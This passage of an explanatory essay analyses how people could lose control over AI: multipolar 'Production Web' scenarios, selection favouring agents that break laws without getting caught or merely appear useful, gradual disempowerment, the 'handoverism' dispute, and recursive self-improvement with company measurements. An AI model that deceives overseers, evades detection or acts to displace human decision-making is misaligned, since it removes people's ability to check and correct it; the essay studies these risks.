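Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, looks at the competition itself in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and different participants can fill each role.

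He then tells several versions of one story, the "Production Web". In one, software replaces managers first and engineers later, and in another the order is reversed. Companies that automate make deals faster and begin to trade mainly with one another. Human-run banks become too slow for these companies, which switch either to digital currencies or to banks that have also automated. Countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In every version, people eventually lose control and then die out as the companies use up farmland, water and air.

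Changing any single participant therefore does little good. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that a market's structure explains such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms, and he would ask whether it has monopolies, regulators and unions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many participants, in which nobody can trace the harm to any one of them.

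The ending of Critch's story depends on imperfect alignment as well as competition, though. Automated companies that served their shareholders faithfully would spend some of their enormous wealth on the food and water shareholders need to live. In the story, the companies' real objectives are instead opaque networks of numbers that training has tuned for productive business. A milder version of the story doesn't require imperfect alignment, because owners who repeatedly give up checks to keep pace, as the distributors did, can lose track of what their companies are doing.

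Competition also doesn't always push in this direction. Critch himself cites work showing that companies in some industries have raced to improve their safety standards. But the argument holds even if AI doesn't make competition fiercer, since the distributors stopped checking under ordinary competition.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks makes the most general form of the argument. Evolution by natural selection, he points out, does not require genes. It requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

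1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies and armies will want AI agents with different skills, goals and rules.
2. Retention: each version resembles the one before. Developers build new models from earlier ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt the agents that work best, and competitors imitate them.

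He expects this process to favour "selfish" agents, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so it earns more on average, and more companies adopt it.

A small advantage is enough for loose agents to become the majority if there are many rounds of copying. Suppose one agent in a hundred follows the looser rule and leaves 10% more copies each round than a strict agent. The ratio of loose to strict agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so loose agents are the majority after 49 rounds. If companies replace their agents every month, that takes about four years.

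But people can also change the agents between rounds. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, has a separate term for this:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the trait (1 for a loose agent, 0 for a strict one), *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures the effect of the advantage in copying, and the last term measures the effect of changes from one version to the next, including deliberate corrections. In the example, correcting one loose agent in eleven each round cancels the trait's advantage, since 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. If developers and regulators correct more than that, the trait dies out.

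Selection by human buyers may resemble domestication more than evolution in the wild. Farmers bred docile cattle by choosing which animals had calves, and developers can go further by retraining a model they dislike. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, web browsers evolved until Google Chrome displaced the slow and insecure Internet Explorer. Users wanted that result, which supports the comparison with domestication.

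Hendrycks's paper provides material for three replies. First, buyers can tell whether a browser is slow, but an agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Second, buyers choose what is good for themselves, and a company may be glad to have an agent that breaks the law without getting caught. Third, people act as breeders only while they develop the systems themselves. If AI systems develop the next generation, people have less influence over its traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI helps to build systems that are more intelligent but harder for people to interpret.

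These replies show how domestication could fail, though not that it will. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also makes his conclusion sound more alarming than it is. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, selfish machines have been common since the Industrial Revolution, so selfishness in this sense does not, without further argument, show that AI agents will deceive people and seek power. Hendrycks also accepts that economic coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

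### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, gives two reasons why economies and governments have served people. One is that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions have needed people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70% of output. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator depends on police who could refuse to shoot. States also built schools partly because they needed educated workers.

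If AI replaces this labour, governments and companies can prosper without most people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and automated security forces would make protest less threatening.

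People could keep their wealth but lose influence over where the economy and the government are going, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment". They accept that people might even grow richer, at least for a time. People would still have their votes and their shares, so they could own the AI companies, or vote to tax them and live comfortably on the proceeds. But the politicians they elected would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. The state would also no longer need its citizens' taxes, even as they came to depend on it for income.

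The comparison with oil states supports this argument but also shows its limits. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners also keep considerable political influence in countries that no longer need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and officials on whom the state still depends. But as they point out, no known society has done without human labour, so nobody can say how well votes alone would protect people.

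Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative scenario is similar, describe only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people in real societies organise and fight back. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to provoke social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, and that conflict could divert or reverse the slide.

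*Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice and resist, and argues that companies profiting from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That is plausible, as tobacco companies did this for decades. Governments did eventually restrict smoking, though, which is the kind of feedback Jedlička finds missing from the argument. His criticism makes a gradual loss of control less certain, but it doesn't show that opposition would come in time, or succeed while citizens could still withhold their labour.

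### Relying on better software

People already rely on software that is much better than they are, and they do not seem to have lost control of anything important. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) lists this as the main counterargument to a line of reasoning in five steps:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to them.
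3. AI systems will also be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human standards.

The counterargument is strongest against the fourth step. A navigation program makes hundreds of small decisions on a journey, but the driver chooses the destination and can see whether the car has arrived. Who is in control therefore depends much less on how many decisions software makes than on whether people still set the aims and can recognise failure.

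People have difficulty recognising failure when they order work that is too advanced for them to judge. AI Impacts quotes an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many people apply, and the child cannot tell an honest manager from one who is just good at interviews. The child legally owns the company, but this gives them very little protection.

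People manage to control organisations with more expertise than they have. A patient cannot check a surgeon's work, and few voters understand monetary policy, so they depend on other experts, courts, rival organisations and the conscience of the people inside. AI could take over some of these roles, for instance by checking other AI systems. That would depend on whether the checking systems are themselves trustworthy, and it would still leave no employees who might refuse an order.

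### The dispute over "handoverism"

In November 2026 AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should eventually let AI systems take charge. Critics call the plan to do so, or the drift towards it, "handoverism". The policy writer Dean Ball calls it a "silent consensus" in the industry, but the alignment researcher Jan Leike denies this and disavows the idea, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

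Early in November Altman said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they had to lose "all agency and control and voice in the future" in exchange. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He added that avoiding it would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

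Three days later the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, attributed the opposite view to some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, they agreed that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed the account. The next day Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compares government by AI to autocracy in his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He argues that nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocracy made better decisions.

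According to The Straits Times, he had said in February that people would want AI to take over where lives or safety are at stake, and had predicted in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and give orders to people. The February remark fits his present position if he meant tasks such as medical diagnosis. The 2024 remark is harder to reconcile with that position, although he could predict this without recommending it.

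Almost nobody defends a handover openly. The OpenAI employee "roon" comes closest, saying that a handover is easy to oppose in principle but that betting on the future of machines has been the best predictor of success for decades. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants people to stay in charge by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor and stay ahead of the others. He accepts that this will fail on the industry's current path. Mowshowitz objects that Barak's plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to impose. Mowshowitz believes that AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan, and that the only acceptable alternative is not to build superintelligence.

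Amodei distinguishes AI that governs people from AI that carries out tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He opposes the first. He says his view of the second is mixed, because it could save many lives but could also seriously disrupt jobs, and in some areas it may not be worth it. He would also consider limits on letting AI build its own successors. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he accuses rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human control while selling the same kind of automation as Anthropic.

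He has a point about the products, but his distinction is only clear in extreme cases. An official who has an AI draft a regulation is delegating a task, but if nobody in the ministry can still judge the draft, the AI is in effect deciding what the regulation says. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes AI that would gather citizens' opinions and help them reach a consensus. Here too, the citizens keep the decision only if they can check the result. Apollo Research wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development work they have automated, so that officials could notice a handover in that work while it was still happening.

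## How AI progress and revenue feed further AI progress

An AI developer that hands its research over to an AI system gets a better system, which can then take over more of the research, whereas a distributor that lets an AI system sign its contracts doesn't improve the system by doing so. A more capable model also attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the data centres that train the next model. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Economists who have modelled the process find that it can also die down, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find.

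People usually call the research loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they disagree about what counts. A note for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, lists several uses of the term. Some people mean any feedback from a model's abilities to better models. Others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or AI development that runs without people. Some feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design computers. Here, RSI means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, and "full" RSI means that this research needs no human.

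### When a feedback loop speeds up or dies down

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might develop, gave an example in a talk at Anthropic in 2023. An AI system that does research takes three months to write three papers, which together double the efficiency of its software, so two copies can then run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

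The general version uses a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. They define software efficiency, *A*, by how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level. By their figures, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, shrank by a factor of 700 in seven years. The model says that *A* improves at the rate

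d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^(1−*b*) · *L*^*a*

where *L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. At *a* = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* · *L*^*a* / *A*^*b*. If the number of researchers stays the same and *b* is above zero, growth slows down.

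Once AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*a*−*b*). Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*a*−*b*), so the growth rate rises as the software improves if *a* is greater than *b*. With *a* − *b* = 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and with *a* − *b* = −0.2 it takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows how these small differences compound when the first doubling takes a year.

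| *a* − *b* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

At 0.2, the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, which does not happen in any real process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because it requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. Retraining a large model, for example, takes months. In reply to a similar objection, Davidson argued that a developer with vastly better software could train for one month instead of three and lose only two thirds of the computation. That would shorten the cycle considerably but not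 bring it close to zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and that would be fast enough to cause most of the problems people worry about.

Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, use a single number, *r* = *a*/*b*, to describe whether the loop accelerates. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and the loop accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the example with the papers, *r* is about 2.4 if the second doubling takes four papers and 0.7 if it takes eight. Data on image recognition, which Davidson cited in 2023, put *r* just above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he wrote with Thomas Houlden in 2025, uses a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance that automated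 AI research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the loop would accelerate. If *a* is 1, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last at the central estimate, 0.6 times as long at the top of that range and 2.8 times as long at the bottom. These figures also don't account for what research needs besides researchers.

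### Experiments, chips and people as bottlenecks

AI research depends heavily on experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the models it released and 90% for experiments. So millions of AI researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same chips.

Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on computing for experiments, so that doubling both doubles it but doubling only the researchers raises it by 41%. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, progress accelerates if researchers and computing both grow along with the software, because *a* − *b* is 0.2. If the number of chips stays fixed, *a* is in effect only 0.5, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. An estimate of *r* from years when staff and computing grew together can therefore be too high for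 a period when only AI labour grows.

If research needs people and experiments in fixed proportions, adding AI researchers without running more experiments soon stops helping. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well staff and computing can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

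Davidson considered the computing needed for experiments the strongest objection to a rapid acceleration, though not a decisive one. AI researchers could find mistakes in an experiment before it starts, stop it once the answer is clear and learn more from each result. They could also concentrate on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools for an existing model. These are plausible ways to save computing, but nobody has shown how much they would save in total.

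Software improvements may also need larger training runs to increase capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the level of software and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the developer buys more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past software progress brought greater gains in large training runs. This pattern may be inherent to AI, or researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because computing kept growing.

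Progress is also limited if AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the unimproved part holds it back. They also think AI may improve first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while progress in messier work stays slow.

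People are also a bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly, the whole process would be at most ten times faster. Human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company found that its AI agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so a session without those waits would take about a fifth of the time. A developer in a race therefore has a strong reason to stop waiting for people, just as the distributors had a reason to stop checking contracts.

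Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds bottlenecks outside the laboratory. However fast the research goes, customers take time to adopt new models and regulators take time to permit them. These delays limit AI's effect on the economy. It is less clear that they limit the research itself, since a developer can use a new model internally before releasing it.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI system able to build a more capable successor would face the same problem as its makers, because nobody has a reliable way to give that successor the right goals. A system with goals of its own might therefore refuse to build one. This is a reason to expect fewer explosive cycles of self-improvement, but people have the same incentive to hold back, and they build more capable systems anyway. An AI system that is under the same competitive pressure, or that follows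 its developer's orders, might do the same.

### What the companies have measured

Most of the evidence on AI doing AI research comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic's June report contains several kinds of this evidence, and the company acknowledges many of their weaknesses in the text and footnotes.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code each engineer adds per day | 8 times the 2024 level by spring 2026 | Counts lines of code, whatever their value |
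| Staff estimates of their own output with the model Mythos Preview | 4 times as much, the median of 130 answers | People tend to overestimate such gains |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | From 3 times faster (May 2025) to 52 times (April 2026) | Depends on how inefficient the original code is |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | AI's choice better in 64% of cases, up from 51% | Covers only moments when the human had taken a detour |
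| Solving an open problem in AI safety | Agents closed 97% of a performance gap, two researchers 23% | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models |

Counting lines of code probably exaggerates the gain most. In a study that MIT Sloan reported on in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

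AI has so far lacked judgement about what to try next. To test this, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The share of suggestions judged better rose from 51% to 64% over five months. Every model faced the same test, so the rise is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the models have better judgement than researchers, because the test only included moments when the researcher had gone off course. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

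Surveys of staff are also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on one, citing its small sample and how the company had framed the questions. It also objected that the report had overlooked that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. Tom's Hardware points out a larger gap in the June report, which doesn't separate progress made by AI doing research from progress due to more computing, more data and human researchers.

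In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. From internal messages and other work records, Anthropic found that Claude worked at this level in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It found no area where Claude had reached AL5. Anthropic notes, however, that its own models made the ratings. The index also measures how much of the work is automated, which can rise a great deal without making progress much faster.

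OpenAI publishes a different measure, the share of real research tasks that its agents complete without help. In its update *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are hard to reconcile with *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), in which the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's earlier figures as flat. But the results varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

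In the same update, OpenAI says it asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with 60% of its staff and the agents gets as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a much smaller gain than the fourfold one Anthropic's staff reported, though the questions and the companies differ.

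Tests outside the companies show how far agents are from doing research alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models have come out since. In *RSI Bench*, a set of 45 AI research tasks that Scale AI published in December, agents start from a working solution and try to improve it. Their score is how much of the gap to the best possible result they close. Yi and Gosai's *Introducing RSI Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 29.7%, but that no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. The best possible result can be unrealistic, such as a model that never makes an error, so even an excellent human researcher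 might score far below 100%.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys academic studies and reaches a similar view. AI systems can retain useful changes they make to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making further changes, but no study yet shows self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Has AI made AI progress faster?

Anthropic sets its threshold for dangerous acceleration at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. It then gave METR eleven weeks to examine internal test scores and training data and to interview staff.

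METR's report, published on 5 November, concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Taken literally, that means that without this help, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts that days before the report came out, Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

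This is the best evidence so far that the research loop has a large effect, but outsiders can't check its most important part. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company said this evidence could help competitors. He also notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. A story about rapidly improving AI would help the sale. But reaching the threshold would commit Anthropic to stricter security and monitoring, so it also had a reason to deny having reached it.

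Critics have also questioned the cause. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions the objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing, which has grown even faster. Rodriguez says METR considered this explanation and rejected it. METR may well be right, since it saw the data, but the public needs to see its reasons, among other things.

Even if AI has doubled the speed of progress, the loop may not be self-sustaining. A good tool can double researchers' output once without causing any further speedup. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep accelerating even if an AI company hired nobody and bought no more chips. According to Rodriguez, the line through Anthropic's test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. That single bend fits a one-time jump in speed at least as well as a continuing acceleration, and a year of data is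 too little to tell them apart.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measured capability with the research organisation Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They set *r* at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. With that value, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

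Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If its staff correctly reported a fourfold increase in output, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase. The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has improved. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when all improvements are counted. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% that the staff reports imply. But the staff probably overestimated their gains, and research effort has lately grown faster than before, which lowers *r*. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to internal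 coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In METR's note of July 2026, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

Forecasts vary accordingly. In an August 2025 study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that software and computing together would grow three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In September more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, published a joint paper. According to Exame, a Brazilian magazine, the researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take months. Extending a trend this way assumes that none of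 the bottlenecks gets worse in the meantime.

People may not notice an explosion until it is already under way. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. If only those who profit from the feedback loop can see it speeding up, nobody else can decide in time whether to intervene.

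### How revenue pays for more capable AI

The investment loop can run without automated researchers. Better models bring in more revenue, and that revenue, along with money invested in the hope of more, pays for data centres to train better models. Anthropic's growth shows how fast this can happen. The German stock-market page *Anthropic Aktie* puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November then raised $81.3 billion.

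The two loops already feed each other within Anthropic. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports, from the share prospectus, that from April 2026 the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its staff costs, excluding share-based pay. By September this use had grown more than 250-fold since January. List prices overstate what Anthropic spends to run its own model, but the growth shows that the company is directing computing to its own work. Anthropic told investors that this internal use "compounds" its gains and strengthens its lead. The investment loop thus supplies chips whose shortage might otherwise hold back the research loop.

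A threshold for money can be calculated in the same way as the one for research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more computing raises capability as much as an equal improvement in software. If so, revenue and computing can sustain an acceleration by themselves when each point on Epoch's index raises a developer's spending on computing by more than about 15%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index has risen by about 15 points a year. If spending follows revenue, it grows by less than 8% per point. Anthropic's twelvefold growth would correspond to about 18% per point, but part of it came from customers who might otherwise have paid OpenAI, and part from people finding more uses for models they already had. The industry as a whole therefore seems to be below the threshold, though one company can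 be above it for a while.

Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of what the developers spend, so expectations of future sales can drive the loop before those sales arrive. Large technology companies also build data centres for the developers. After the first quarter, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. Amazon then raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in July. Much of this money goes to the chip designer Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $96.2 billion, Fortune reported in August.

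Once companies have committed the money, stopping becomes expensive. A developer that borrows $40 billion for chips at 7% interest and repays it over five years owes almost $10 billion a year whether or not it trains new models, while the chips become outdated. Contracts for electricity and buildings have a similar effect. Valuations add to the pressure. Anthropic, for example, was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much only if they expect revenue to keep growing fast.

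But losing revenue hurts an indebted developer more than pausing training does. A developer that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers, and may earn more for a few months. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and stayed in business. A developer that pauses loses revenue later if rivals release better models and its customers leave. Debt therefore makes it harder for one developer to stop alone for a long time, but would be much less of an obstacle to a pause that all the leading developers joined.

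### Power, memory chips and doubtful investors

This growth cannot continue for long. If the four companies' spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would exceed the world economy's present output in less than nine years. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP. The loop can avoid it only if AI makes the economy grow much faster. A survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives found little sign of this, as nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

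Electricity and local opposition may slow the loop sooner. Epoch AI's September ranking lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, drawing about 946 megawatts. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor, and building power stations and grid connections takes years. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Economist report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years. That is a small fraction of planned spending, but it shows that people with no say in how AI companies are run can still affect how fast they build.

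The supply of memory chips is a further constraint. AI processors need large amounts of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from three manufacturers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. New memory factories take years to build, and the manufacturers hesitate to expand because the boom might end before the factories open. When memory is scarce, extra spending mostly raises prices instead of the number of processors, so revenue does less to improve AI capability.

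Investors can also lose confidence in the growth. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, business customers' spending on Anthropic's models grew by only 0.5% in October, and average prices for AI computing fell by more than 21% in six weeks. These figures cover only customers of Ramp, a payments company that serves many technology firms, so they may not represent the whole market. Shortly after Anthropic listed, its share price at one point fell to within five cents of the $83 offer price. The loop can also work in reverse, because disappointing revenue makes capital more expensive. Companies would then build fewer data centres, and AI progress would slow without anyone having decided to slow it.

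These brakes work on buildings, power lines, chip factories and loans, which governments can see and regulate. They would restrain the research loop only to the extent that it needs more computing power. If experiments are the bottleneck, whoever controls the supply of chips and electricity can largely set the pace of AI progress. But if AI researchers can keep improving software on existing chips, progress could continue to accelerate after the last new data centre opened, and only the developers, or someone with authority over how they use their chips, could slow it down.

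## How fast change outruns decisions

Even a government with full authority over AI companies would need time to use it. To control a process, people have to notice that something has changed, understand what it means, decide what to do and act. If the process moves quickly, their decision may suit a situation that has already passed. An inspector who visits a restaurant once a year can catch a slow decline in hygiene but not a bad batch of fish. Whether a delay is too long depends on how fast things change.

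### How much changes during a delay

Suppose a quantity doubles every *D* months and people take *T* months to respond to it. Before the response takes effect, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*).

If a law takes 24 months to pass and come into force, a quantity that doubles every four months doubles six times before then, growing 64-fold. The table shows the growth for other delays and doubling times.

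| Response time | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold | 4-fold |

Only the ratio of *T* to *D* matters, so halving the speed of progress helps as much as passing the law in half the time. Either would reduce the 64-fold growth to 8-fold. Doubling the speed of progress squares the growth factor, which is one reason to worry about METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez points out that each round also leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next.

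Rapid growth doesn't automatically make a law ineffective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "control lag" to describe what happens when important changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess them and respond. It stresses that lag alone does not prove a loss of control, because existing safeguards may cover the change, or a developer may hold a system back until new safeguards are ready. Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A duty to report serious incidents will be as useful in 2028 as in 2026, whereas a test of specific abilities may be out of date before the law that requires it takes effect.

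### The argument from speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) turns this problem into an argument with four premises:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
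4. If people are not involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

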